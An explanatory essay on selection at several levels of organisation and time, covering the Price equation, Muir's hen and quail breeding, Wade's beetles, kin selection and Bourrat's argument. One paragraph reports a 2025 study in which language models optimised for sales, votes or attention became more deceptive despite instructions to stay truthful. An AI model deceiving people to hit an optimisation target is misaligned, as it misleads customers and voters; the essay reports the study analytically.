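# Selection pressures across organisational and temporal scales, and misalignment between levels of optimisation

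## What does it mean for levels of selection to be misaligned?

Levels of selection are misaligned when whatever raises success at one level, or over one period, lowers what someone values at another. Selection is change in a population that happens because some variants survive, spread or leave copies at a higher rate than others. Biologists developed the idea for organisms, but it also applies to cells multiplying at different rates inside a body, firms growing or failing in a market, and states outlasting or absorbing their neighbours. A level is any scale at which one can compare entities for success. For example, a cell line that outgrows its neighbours may kill the body it lives in. Misalignment can also occur across time, as when a firm raises this quarter's profit by cutting the research that its profits in ten years depend on.

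*Economic Analysis of Social Issues*, a textbook by Grant (2019), gives an everyday example. Everyone in a full football stadium is seated until one fan in the front row stands up. She blocks two or three people behind her, who stand and block six or seven more, and soon the whole crowd is standing. Each fan sees better by standing, given what the people in front are doing, but nobody sees better than when everyone was sitting, and everyone's back hurts. If the fans could vote, they would probably vote to sit. Standing only gives a fan an advantage over other fans, which disappears once everybody stands. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a Harvard Crimson review of the economist Fred Hirsch, uses a circus crowd on tiptoe to make the same point about status: a new dress from Paris is worth little if everyone else wears one.

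The fans in the stadium respond to one another, which is not, strictly speaking, selection. No fans drop out, and taller fans don't replace shorter ones. Much writing on the subject conflates the two processes.

### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard account of what selection in the strict sense needs. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions:

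1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differences in success: individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates. The expected rate is their fitness.
3. Heritability: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

Godfrey-Smith's chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* treats such a summary as a conditional statement that evolution should be expected wherever the conditions hold. The conditions aren't specific to organisms. Lewontin pointed out that replacing "individual" with "population" gives a description of how one population comes to make up more of a species. Inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic. Scarcity isn't required either, since two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster.

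Molecules can meet the conditions for natural selection. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who put RNA in a test tube with a copying enzyme and the building blocks for more RNA. Copying errors produced mutants. When the researchers added a chemical that hinders RNA synthesis, one mutant took over because it doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. A variant's fitness therefore depends on its environment.

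Several levels can meet the conditions at once, and they may conflict. Lewontin reported that in the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle in the cell fluid multiplies at the expense of the normal one, but a mould that carries only mutant particles dies. Selection among particles favours the mutant while selection among moulds opposes it, so the mixture persists. Some gene variants in house mice involve three levels: they get into more than their share of working sperm, they leave mice with two copies sterile, and they can drive a small population extinct. Where selection at a higher level doesn't oppose the favoured variant, it quickly replaces its rival. In evening primroses, one type of pollen beats another by 2.7 to 1, and at that rate the losing gene becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. The conflicts that biologists can still observe are therefore mostly ones in which the opposing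 pressures balance, so they are a poor guide to how often levels conflict or which level usually prevails.

Lewontin also wrote in 1970 that theories of selection above and below the individual were abundant, but that direct verification was almost wholly absent. His conditions show that selection can act on firms or states, but evidence is still needed that it does. Heritability is the condition most likely to fail, since a firm seldom has offspring and can drop a practice before the practice ruins it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes interactors, which meet their environment as cohesive wholes, from replicators, which pass on copies of themselves. This distinction helps with heritability because a firm may be the interactor while its accounting methods or pay scheme are the replicators, which other firms copy.

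### Selection, incentives and deliberate optimisation

Optimisation is any process that pushes a system towards higher values of some measure. Selection is one such process, but actors who respond to incentives can produce much the same result, and so can a planner with a stated goal. *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), contains an example of all three.

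A thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns 1,000 dollars a month before pollution losses, but its waste costs every farm on the lake 1 dollar a month. If all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter removes a farm's waste for 300 dollars a month, so all the owners install one and earn 700. Then one owner switches his filter off. He earns 999, and everyone else earns 699. If *k* other farms have switched off, an owner earns 999 − *k* without a filter and 700 − *k* with one, so switching off gains him 299 dollars a month however many others have done it. The other owners switch off one after another, and profits fall back to zero.

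In that example, the same owners change what they do because of incentives. Now suppose that 750 of the thousand owners will never use filters and the other 250 will never give them up. The farms with filters lose 50 dollars a month and go bankrupt, while the farms without them earn 250 and buy the empty sites. The filters vanish from the lake as before, but this time the cause is selection. Or suppose one company owns all thousand farms and tells its manager to maximise profit. The manager installs every filter because the company bears the whole cost of its own waste. But if the target leaves out a village that swims in the lake, the manager will sacrifice the swimming whenever that raises profit. This deliberate optimisation removes the conflict among the farms but allows another between the company and the village.

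Each cause requires different evidence. Showing selection requires records of entry, exit and copying, to establish that the mix of farms changed because some kinds failed. Showing the effect of an incentive requires evidence that the same owner acts differently when the rewards change. For deliberate optimisation, one needs to identify the target and what it leaves out.

The remedies also differ. Moral persuasion might work on Steve, but not on the stubborn owners, who by assumption never change their minds. A fine of more than 300 dollars a month for polluting works in both cases. It works immediately if owners respond to it, but if they don't, it works only as fast as farms fail. The company's manager needs a better goal, which can be hard to specify because people rarely know everything they want from a goal until they see what satisfies it. *Don't Over-Optimize Things*, a post on the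 Effective Altruism Forum, imagines Bob planning a trip for Alice. His plans get worse the longer he optimises, and eventually they involve clearing a street for a runway and having Alice parachute onto the hotel roof.

In a 2025 paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*, Batu El and James Zou optimised language models (the systems behind chatbots) to win customers, votes and attention in simulated settings. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The experimenters chose what to reward, so the result is stronger evidence about deliberate optimisation than about real markets, where buyers can learn who lied to them.

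In practice the processes mix. Investors set a target, managers respond to it, and firms that miss it disappear. A claim that "competition" caused some harm is incomplete without an account of which of these processes produced it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory supplies the standard model of the incentive problem. Shrink the lake to two farms, A and B, keep the filter at 300 dollars a month, and let each farm's waste cost both farms 200 (a figure picked for the illustration). Monthly profits are then:

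| | B filters | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **A filters** | A 700, B 700 | A 500, B 800 |
| **A pollutes** | A 800, B 500 | A 600, B 600 |

If B filters, A earns 800 by polluting and 700 by filtering. If B pollutes, A earns 600 by polluting and 500 by filtering. So A does better by polluting whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both pollute and earn 600 each, though each would earn 700 if both filtered. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other. LibreTexts' *Frameworks for collective action* extends the dilemma to any joint effort in which taking part takes time or money.

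The outcome in which both pollute is an equilibrium because neither owner gains by changing only his own choice. An equilibrium is stable, but not necessarily good. Not every bad equilibrium is a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, for instance, each side would cooperate if it could count on the other to do the same.

These numbers reflect an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who chooses. By polluting, A saves 300 and loses 200 to its own waste, for a net gain of 100, while B loses 200. The gap is far wider on the thousand-farm lake, where Steve gains 299 dollars a month and the other farms together lose 999.

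Repetition can change the result, and then a good deal depends on the time horizon, the period over which an actor counts consequences. Suppose each owner filters for as long as the other does, and pollutes for good after the other's first lapse. Polluting now brings an extra 100 this month and costs 100 in every later month. If an owner values a dollar next month at a fraction *d* of a dollar today, keeping the filter on pays when

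100 ≤ 100 × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = 100 × *d* / (1 − *d*),

which holds when *d* is at least one half. An owner who plans to sell up at the end of the month has no such reason to hold back. The point is an old one. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, credits David Hume with seeing that the discounting of future benefits matters, where Thomas Hobbes had in effect analysed a game played once. Hume also saw that numbers matter. With a thousand farms the threat loses most of its force, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes, the members of a large group who still cooperate cannot punish free riders by stopping without hurting themselves.

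Selection also has time horizons. If a market bankrupts every firm that cannot pay next month's bills, it does so regardless of what those firms would have earned in year ten.

### Scale, time and whose values

Misalignment thus has two axes, scale and time. The stadium shows a conflict of scale in which the individual gain and the collective loss arrive almost together. A conflict over time needs only one actor. For example, a man who owns a whole pond and overstocks it in spring may lose his fish by autumn.

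Selection at either a lower or a higher level of organisation can harm the other, where "higher" means larger or more inclusive, not better. Lewontin classed cancer as selection among cells, in which the tumour's cells harm the whole body by dividing faster than normal ones and crowding them out. Selection on wholes can also hurt the parts. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin argued that a tribe with many courageous, sympathetic and faithful members would conquer a tribe without them, though the bravest men would tend to die in greater numbers. He also ranked obedience among the most useful qualities a tribe could have, because "any form of government is better than none". That may be true for winning wars, but an obedient, victorious tribe can still be wretched to live in, and its victory does not benefit the tribe it conquers.

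Anyone who claims that levels are misaligned has to specify who is harmed. In the *Aspergillus* mould, the opposition is only between two directions of change, and nobody's values are at stake. Cells have no values either, and cancer is bad because of what it does to a person. In the stadium, the people who cause the harm also suffer it. In other cases they are different people, and cooperation itself can be harmful. Firms that agree to keep prices high escape their own prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense, and the public may be glad when two guilty suspects betray each other. Individual and collective incentives also frequently align, and Grant warns that government intervention may then make things worse.

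### Where the idea comes from

The parts of this idea have separate histories. The logic of free riding is arguably in Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon argues against obeying the law if one can escape punishment. Darwin appealed to selection among groups in answer to Alfred Russel Wallace, who had denied in 1869 that natural selection could explain human morality, according to Hale's *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*. In 1966 George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* turned many biologists against loose claims that traits exist for the good of the group. In 1968 Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" described herders who each add one more animal to a shared pasture because each keeps the whole gain and bears only a small share of the damage. In 1970 George Price published the equation that biologists later used to account for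 selection within and between groups. Alexander's 2014 essay brought these themes to people who write about AI. It is named after Moloch, the devouring god of Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", and discusses fourteen cases, including arms races, cancer, sweatshops and the fish farms.

The essay's general claim is that when competitors can gain an edge by giving up something they value, those who give it up prosper and the rest must follow or disappear. Everyone ends up with about the same relative standing as before, but without the thing they gave up. Others took up the name Moloch. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, blamed Moloch for the pace of AI development. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) based a student paper, *Why They're Worried*, on contributions from 37 signatories of that call.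 They found that several described the same competitive pressure, though only Tegmark mentioned Moloch by name. El and Zou also took their title from the essay.

Alexander's essay treats selection and incentives as one thing, which weakens its analysis. Its island of rats is an example of selection, because the sects that make art spend less time finding food and die out. Steve and the other fish farmers are responding to incentives when they decide whether to run their filters. The difference affects how strong an objection is. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume wholly selfish people, and that making them only 95% selfish would let niceness win. That is a fair objection to the fish farm example, since a little conscience, or a little willingness to punish cheats, may keep enough filters running. It is weaker against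 the rat example, where the nicer sects leave fewer descendants. But the essay assumes, without showing, that the differences between rat sects are lasting and heritable, and that competition is harsh enough to kill off the artists before anything else changes.

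## How do selection within groups and selection between groups combine?

Selection can act within groups, through differences in success among members of the same group, and between groups, through differences in success among whole groups. When both happen at once, the two effects add up, and either can outweigh the other. Darwin's brave tribesmen die in greater numbers than the cautious members of their tribe, but their tribe defeats other tribes, so bravery spreads if the between-group effect is larger. Selection analysed as the joint result of the two effects is called multilevel selection, and the usual tool is George Price's equation.

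### The Price equation

Take a population of cooperators and defectors that live in groups. A cooperator gives up some offspring of its own to help everyone in its group, and a defector takes the help without giving any. If offspring always take after their parents, the change over one generation is

*W* × Δ*P* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w* × Δ*p*)

where

- *P* is the share of cooperators in the whole population, and Δ*P* is the change in that share from one generation to the next;
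- *W* is the average number of offspring per individual in the whole population;
- *p* is the share of cooperators in one group, and Δ*p* is the change in it;
- *w* is the average number of offspring per member of that group;
- E is an average across groups, in which each group counts in proportion to its starting size;
- Cov is the covariance across groups, which is the average of *w* × *p* minus the average of *w* times the average of *p*. It is positive when groups with more cooperators also leave more offspring per member.

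The covariance is the between-group effect, and the last term is the within-group effect. Dividing each by *W* gives its contribution to the change in the overall share of cooperators.

Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Cooperators help their group, so a defector leaves 2 + 4*p* offspring, where *p* is the fraction of cooperators in its group. A cooperator receives the same help but leaves 0.5 fewer offspring because it also gives help. The parents then die.

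| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators at the start** | 80 of 100 (0.80) | 20 of 100 (0.20) | 100 of 200 (0.50) |
| **Offspring per defector** | 5.2 | 2.8 | |
| **Offspring per cooperator** | 4.7 | 2.3 | |
| **Cooperators among the offspring** | 376 of 480 (0.783) | 46 of 270 (0.170) | 422 of 750 (0.563) |

The proportion of cooperators falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole. The overall rise occurs because group 1, which is mostly cooperators, produces 480 of the 750 offspring and so makes up a larger share of the new population than of the old one. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

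The equation separates the between-group effect from the within-group effect. Average offspring per member (*w*) is 4.8 in group 1, 2.7 in group 2 and 3.75 overall. The average of *w* × *p* is (4.8 × 0.80 + 2.7 × 0.20) / 2 = 2.19. Subtracting the product of the averages, 3.75 × 0.50 = 1.875, leaves a covariance of 0.315, and dividing by 3.75 gives a between-group effect of +0.084. In each group *w* × Δ*p* is −0.08, so the within-group effect is −0.08 / 3.75, or −0.021. The two effects add up to +0.063, the rise in *p* from 0.50 to 0.563.

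If each group instead starts with 50 cooperators, with the same costs and benefits, every defector leaves 4 offspring and every cooperator leaves 3.5. The overall share of cooperators falls from 0.50 to 175/375, or 0.467. The covariance is zero because the groups are identical, so only the within-group loss remains. Selection between groups requires differences between groups, just as selection among individuals requires differences among individuals. With these payoffs, the overall share of cooperators rises if the groups start with 68 and 32 cooperators, but not if they start with 67 and 33.

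The differences between groups also have to last, or something has to renew them. If the original two groups keep growing separately and never mix, the overall share of cooperators rises to about 0.68 in the fifth generation and then starts to fall. By then nearly everyone descends from group 1, where the share of defectors has been rising from the start. If the offspring instead pool and form new groups of 100 at random, the new groups are nearly alike and the overall share of cooperators starts to fall immediately.

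### Two kinds of group success, and Williams' rule

A group can succeed by producing more individuals or by producing more groups. In the worked example, group 1 succeeds by leaving more individuals, and we count how many of them cooperate. When groups found other groups, as when a colony splits, we instead count the groups of each type. A large group may grow without ever dividing, while a small one that keeps sending out founders leaves many daughter groups. Biologists often call the two cases multilevel selection 1 and 2, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

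In 1966, George Williams attacked appeals to the good of the group that lacked this sort of accounting. One of them, as *Ronald Fisher and group selection* recounts, was that a species might lower its reproduction in anticipation of scarcity. The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, who spent decades arguing for group selection against the majority, now treats Williams's argument as the foundation of his own. In *Williams’ Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, Wilson (2024) writes: "Group-level adaptations require a process of group-level selection." He then extends the rule to any number of levels, arguing that adaptation at a given level requires selection at that level and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine it.

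Wilson separates this theoretical claim from Williams's empirical claim that selection above the individual is almost always weak. Wilson thinks that only the theoretical claim has held up, and that the balance between levels has to be worked out case by case. He notes that Williams changed his own mind about a few traits, including the virulence of diseases.

The rule applies to adaptations, and not every benefit is an adaptation. Beavers flood land to keep predators away and they eat the trees that taste best. Their ponds may increase or reduce the diversity of species nearby, but Wilson sees no reason to think that beaver ponds exist because more diverse ponds outcompeted less diverse ones, so any good they do is a by-product. He contrasts beavers with the mites that ride on burying beetles, hundreds to a beetle, and breed wherever the beetle breeds. Among the mites on one beetle, selection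 favours those that multiply fastest, even if they harm the beetle. But when a group of mites badly harms its beetle, fewer of them reach the next carcass where beetles breed, so selection between groups favours mites that do less harm. In his own study, the mites did their hosts no measurable harm, but no good either.

So under the rule, groups can still do well by luck, and selection between groups won't necessarily outweigh selection within them. Selection between groups can also produce cooperation inside each group along with warfare between them. By the same logic, peace between groups would require selection among groups of groups.

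### Muir's hens

The best-known experiment on selection between groups is William Muir's work on laying hens at Purdue University. Hens in shared cages peck and sometimes kill each other, and farmers trimmed their beaks to limit the damage. Muir wanted to breed hens that didn't need beak trimming.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed each family of hens that shared a father in one cage, and kept or rejected the family as a unit. He also kept an unselected control line, with one hen to a cage. In the selected line, yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, close to the 9.1% among the control hens. Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237.

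That last change is the "160%" quoted in nearly every retelling. Most of it came from hens living longer. Days of survival doubled, while the laying rate of a living hen rose by less than a third, from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred days. The control hens lived alone, so they can't show how unselected hens would have fared in the same crowded cages in the same years. Better husbandry is unlikely to explain a change that large, but the comparison doesn't rule out some contribution from it.

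The retellings usually add a second experiment. In Wilson's version, and in Binghamton University's *Beyond ‘survival’ of the fittest* (2026), Muir also bred from the single most productive hen in each cage, and after several generations had a strain of aggressive hens whose egg production collapsed. ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), Wilson's interview with Muir, includes a photograph of three bare-necked survivors and explains that the other six hens were killed by their cagemates. Purdue Alumnus magazine reports the same six deaths but describes the victims and killers as a "genetically superior" group that was compared with nine average hens.

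Muir's 1996 abstract mentions no line bred from the best hen in each cage. A companion paper on behaviour, Craig and Muir's *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), compared three stocks, housed singly and in cages of twelve: the group-selected line, the unselected line it came from, and a commercial strain. Muir says in the interview that he demonstrated his results on a poultry company's birds, which outraged the company. Egg companies of the period tested hens in individual cages to tell which bird laid which egg. If the violent hens came from a strain tested this way, breeders had made them violent by ignoring how hens treated their neighbours, rather than by rewarding the worst bully in each cage.

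There is some contrary evidence in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013), which states that the earlier hen research directly compared individual with group selection from the same base population, and that individual selection made survival worse. This is difficult to reconcile with the stocks named in 1996. The superhens story is less well supported than its fame suggests, although the success of breeding by the cage is well documented.

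### Quail, beetles and bacteria

The quail experiment has a cleaner design. Muir and colleagues bred quail for body weight at 43 days and counted any bird that died before then as weighing nothing. They kept sixteen birds to a cage, with a feeding trough about 15 centimetres long. Birds sharing a cage all had the same father in one line and all had different fathers in the other. The researchers used the same statistical method to choose breeders in both lines, so the lines differed only in how the birds were grouped into cages.

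Over 17 rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams a round among birds caged with relatives and by 0.13 grams among birds caged with unrelated birds. Mortality was 6.6% with relatives and 8.5% with unrelated birds. The difference comes from an indirect genetic effect, a heritable effect of one animal's genes on another animal's growth or survival. In a cage of half-siblings, an aggressive bird's relatives tend to be aggressive too, and they reduce one another's weight, so selection works against aggression. Among unrelated birds, the aggressive bird's family avoids most of this harm because the birds it attacks belong to other families. Housing relatives together also makes cages differ from one another, which the Price equation requires for selection between groups.

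Breeding by the group also has drawbacks. Muir and colleagues point out that choosing whole families leaves fewer families to breed from, which raises inbreeding and limits later progress. Animals that do well among their own kind may do badly elsewhere. Muir told ProSocial World about a pig-breeding company that had selected successfully by group until new owners discarded the lines, because ordinary pigs beat up the docile ones whenever farmers mixed them. When mixed, the docile pigs were in the same position as the cooperators in group 2.

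In the 1970s, Michael Wade tested whether groups respond to selection. He kept flour beetles in many separate populations, let each one breed, and used either the largest or the smallest populations to found the next set. Group size diverged between the two treatments, according to Binghamton University. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of livestock breeding, reports that Wade's method worked in both directions even though he had assembled the groups at random, while selection of individuals did not work. Wade reported in 1976 that in populations he left to themselves, the average number of adults fell from over 200 to near 50 in nine intervals of 37 days. Selection among the beetles within each population was making the populations smaller, and group selection for larger populations had to overcome this effect.

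In the treatment where Wade favoured small populations, the beetles evolved to eat more of one another's eggs. The groups with the fewest members founded the most new groups, so cannibalism helped a group succeed. Selection between groups favours whatever traits help groups succeed by the standard that applies, even when those traits harm other members.

*Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler, 2009) describes the closest living equivalent of the worked example, an experiment with two engineered strains of *E. coli*. Producers make a small molecule that leaks out and switches on a gene for antibiotic resistance in any cell it reaches. Non-producers have the gene and respond to the molecule without using resources to make it. With antibiotic present, non-producers grew faster than producers in every mixed culture. But cultures that began with a larger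 share of producers grew more, and when the starting mixtures differed enough, producers increased as a share of the total population even though their share fell in each culture.

The researchers also showed that chance alone could produce the differences. If each new culture starts from a handful of cells, some cultures end up nearly all producers and others nearly all non-producers. Such a bottleneck can keep cooperation going, as can policing inside the group, which takes away the defector's advantage.

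### How strong is the evidence from nature?

These experiments show that groups can respond to selection, but a person built the groups in all of them, and in most a person also chose which groups would reproduce. They therefore don't show how often groups meet the right conditions in nature, which is what Williams was sceptical about. Muir and colleagues write that group selection works better when groups are small, consist of close relatives, rarely exchange members and die out completely when they fail. They add that these conditions seem so rare that most biologists consider classical group selection improbable. Muir expected his hens to respond because a breeder can impose such conditions.

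Water striders, insects that skate on ponds, are closer to a natural case. Some males harass females and others leave them alone. Omar Eldakar, then Wilson's student, set up groups of six males and six females with different mixtures of the two types of male. Aggressive males won more matings in every mixed group, but groups of mostly passive males produced more eggs because the females could feed undisturbed. When Eldakar let the insects move freely, females left any group that contained aggressive males and clustered around the passive ones. The females' choices, rather than the experimenter, therefore created the differences between groups. Selection left a lasting mixture of aggressive and passive males, although a population of only passive males would have been more productive.

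In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Clark and colleagues (2026) searched 2,950 scientific articles and found 280 studies that they judged to support selection at more than one level. The preprint of the review divides these into 180 laboratory experiments and 100 studies in natural settings. About 90% concerned groups of organisms, and the rest dealt with genetic elements, nuclei, cells or communities of several species. Marín and colleagues conclude that multilevel selection has solid empirical support, contrary to what many biologists assume.

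The authors favour the theory. Wade and Eldakar are among them, and Anne Clark comes from the same university as Wilson. This is no reason to doubt their count, which refutes the claim that there is no evidence. But counting supporting studies can't show how often researchers looked for between-group selection and failed to find it, or how strong it was relative to selection within groups. Williams could have accepted a few hundred cases and still held that the effect is usually weak.

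The Price equation is an identity that holds for any population whose parents and offspring can be counted, so a positive between-group term doesn't prove that groups made any difference. Suppose one type of animal leaves 3 offspring and another leaves 2, regardless of which group they live in or who else is in it. If one group of 100 has 80 animals of the first type and another group of 100 has 20, that type's share of the whole population rises from 0.50 among the parents to 0.60 among the offspring. The equation attributes 0.036 of that rise to selection between groups.

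Many researchers therefore use contextual analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* describes as the most widely used method in experimental and field studies of multilevel selection. This regression tests whether the make-up of an animal's group predicts the animal's success after accounting for its own trait. In the example just given, the group's make-up does not. But the method can err in the opposite direction. If every group must leave the same number of offspring, an animal does better among weak neighbours, so the regression shows a group effect even though no group outdoes another. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat objects more generally that the levels are not independent.

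### The dispute with kin selection

Most biologists explain altruism among animals by kin selection, which William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s. A gene for helping can spread if the animals that receive the help are likely to carry it too. Hamilton's rule is that helping spreads when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper in offspring, *b* is the benefit to those it helps, and *r* is how closely related they are. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so giving up one offspring pays if it lets a sibling raise more than two extra. J. B. S. Haldane had joked that he would die for two brothers or eight cousins.

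Wilson argues that kin selection and group selection, which many biologists regarded as rivals for decades, are two ways of accounting for the same process, and that Hamilton himself saw this in 1975 after looking at his theory through Price's equation. The example of the two groups of 100 supports this. Each cooperator's help adds 4 offspring in all, spread over its group, so *b* is 4, and *c* is 0.5. *r* is the difference between the average share of cooperators in a cooperator's group, 68%, and in a defector's group, 32%, which is 0.36. Then *r* × *b* is 1.44, which is more than *c*, and cooperation spreads. When both groups are half cooperators, *r* is zero and cooperation doesn't spread. Multiplying 1.44 − 0.5 by *P* × (1 − *P*), which is 0.25, and dividing by *W* gives 0.063, the same change as before.

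The individuals in the example don't need to belong to the same family. In this broad sense, *r* measures the extent to which cooperators' help goes to other cooperators, and living with relatives is the most common way for that to happen.

Cooperation can sometimes spread even when groups form at random. In that case *r* is one divided by the size of the group, because each animal is always in a group with itself. With *b* at 4 and *c* at 0.5, cooperation spreads in groups of seven or fewer. Wilson emphasises this result because it means that helping can spread without relatives or unusual sorting if it only slightly reduces the helper's own offspring. Yet a cooperator in a group of seven gains 0.57 offspring from its own help and loses only 0.5. Wilson calls it an altruist because it has fewer offspring than groupmates that don't help. A biologist who counts offspring in absolute terms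 would say that it is helping itself and that its behaviour needs no special explanation.

Not everyone accepts that the two accounts are equivalent. Van Veelen, García and colleagues argued in 2012 that the translation from one to the other works for some models and fails for others. Problems arise when the effects of cooperation don't simply add up, for example when a hunt succeeds only if at least half the group joins in. A defender of Hamilton's rule can keep the rule true by defining *b* and *c* as averages over the current population, but these values then shift whenever the population does and give little help in predicting how it will evolve. A larger dispute began in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson attacked kin selection theory in *Nature* and defended group selection. In reply, 137 biologists wrote that the three had misunderstood the theory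 and misrepresented the evidence.

Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner make a different criticism. They accept that kin selection and group selection are not distinct processes, and therefore doubt that biologists need the language of group selection. In a 2007 paper they argued that Hamilton's rule, with *r* understood broadly, already covers whatever multilevel selection describes, and that talk of group selection has mostly caused confusion about what words like "altruism" mean.

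According to Binghamton University's account, Clark answers that an average can be correct and still hide the mechanism. A biologist who knows only that a trait is spreading can't explain why it spreads quickly in one place and slowly in another. A biologist who looks at both levels might find that groups compete fiercely where the trait spreads quickly and little where it spreads slowly. The geneticist Charles Goodnight likewise holds that fully understanding social behaviour requires both approaches.

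West, Griffin and Gardner have the stronger argument if the question is only whether a trait will spread, since one inequality is easier to use than two opposing terms. The group accounts are more useful for telling whether levels are in conflict. A trait that helps everyone a little and one that gains 0.084 between groups while losing 0.021 within them both satisfy Hamilton's rule, but only in the second case will defectors take over as soon as the groups stop differing.

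## Is a conflict between levels a conflict between the short run and the long run?

Conflicts between levels are partly conflicts between the short run and the long run. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat argues that people who see two levels of selection in conflict have often measured success over two different periods. Biologists usually measure an organism's success over one generation, but a species' success over the time species take to die out, which may be millions of years. If a trait does well over the short period and badly over the long one, both results may come from a single process of selection.

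### Bourrat's argument

Bourrat (2015), in *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*, starts from how biologists estimate fitness. They can't observe an expected rate of reproduction, so they infer fitness by counting offspring or extinctions. Comparing fitness this way only works if the things compared share an environment. A mouse may leave ten offspring in a generation and an elephant one, but that doesn't make the mouse fitter, because the two live in different conditions and an elephant's generation lasts far longer. Counts over different periods aren't comparable either, since conditions may change during the longer one.

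From this Bourrat derives a test for whether selection acts separately on individuals and on groups:

1. Compare two types of individual in one environment over one period.
2. Compare groups of those individuals in the same environment over the same period.
3. Check whether the two comparisons point in opposite directions.

Selection acting in opposite directions at the two levels would show that each level has its own process of selection. If the directions agree, the test doesn't show whether there is one process or two, because two processes can also act in the same direction.

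Bourrat applies this to sexual and asexual reproduction, a case that the philosopher Samir Okasha had used to argue for separate levels. A sexual female spends half her effort on sons, who bear no young, while an asexual female has only daughters, so other things being equal an asexual lineage grows twice as fast. But asexual species tend to go extinct sooner, so selection among organisms seems to favour asexual reproduction while selection among species seems to favour sex.

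However, the first count covers perhaps one generation and the second a very long time. Suppose that asexual organisms do better while conditions are stable and sexual ones do better when conditions change. In an invented example, the two kinds start in equal numbers, and the asexual organisms leave twice as many offspring in each of ten stable generations, which gives them a lead of 1,024 to 1. Then a new parasite kills half of the sexual organisms and all but one in 10,000 of the asexual ones, which leaves the sexual organisms ahead by about five to one. Counting individuals over the whole period would then give the same result as counting species.

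Bourrat prefers this explanation partly because long periods usually contain more environmental change than short ones, so a change in conditions could always account for the reversal. He adds that a species consists of organisms, and that a second process would require something further that the simpler account does not need. This is a strong objection to inferring two levels from two mismatched counts, but a weaker argument that there is only one level, since Bourrat has no data that follow sexual and asexual organisms over the same long period.

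A companion paper, *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Bourrat, 2015), extends the argument to the evolution of multicellular organisms. In a blog review, *Pierrick Bourrat on levels, time, and fitness, part 2*, the reviewer looks for a mutation that would help colonies while harming their cells over the same period. In one example, each colony has four cells, every cell founds a new colony, and a mutation makes two of the four stop reproducing. The colony then leaves two daughter colonies instead of four, and its cells leave eight daughter cells instead of sixteen, so success halves at both levels. The reviewer's other attempts failed in the same way, though he did not rule out a counterexample.

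### The two groups over thirty generations

The two groups of 100 used to illustrate the Price equation, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20, show how far a verdict can depend on when one stops counting. If they keep growing and never mix, the result is:

| Generation | Cooperators in group 1 | Cooperators in group 2 | Group 1's share of the population | Cooperators overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
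| 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.783 | 0.170 | 64% | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.746 | 0.119 | 86% | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.704 | 0.078 | 96% | 0.677 |
| 6 | 0.680 | 0.062 | 98% | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.572 | 0.023 | 99.8% | 0.572 |
| 20 | 0.235 | 0.001 | over 99.9% | 0.235 |
| 30 | 0.030 | under 0.001 | over 99.9% | 0.030 |

The overall share of cooperators stops rising once group 1 has almost replaced group 2. It drops below one half in generation 13 and below 1% in generation 35. Someone who stopped after one generation would conclude that selection favours cooperation, but after thirty they would conclude that it favours defection.

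In the short run, selection here favours the trait that helps the group, but in the case of sex it favours the trait that helps the individual. So there is no general rule that selection at lower levels prevails early and selection at higher levels prevails late.

Time doesn't explain the whole conflict either. In the first generation, defectors leave more offspring than cooperators within each group, but across the population cooperators average 4.22 offspring and defectors 3.28. Both comparisons cover the same generation, but the first compares an animal with its groupmates and the second with the whole population. Bourrat's test uses the population-wide comparison, on which the results for individuals and groups agree in the first generation.

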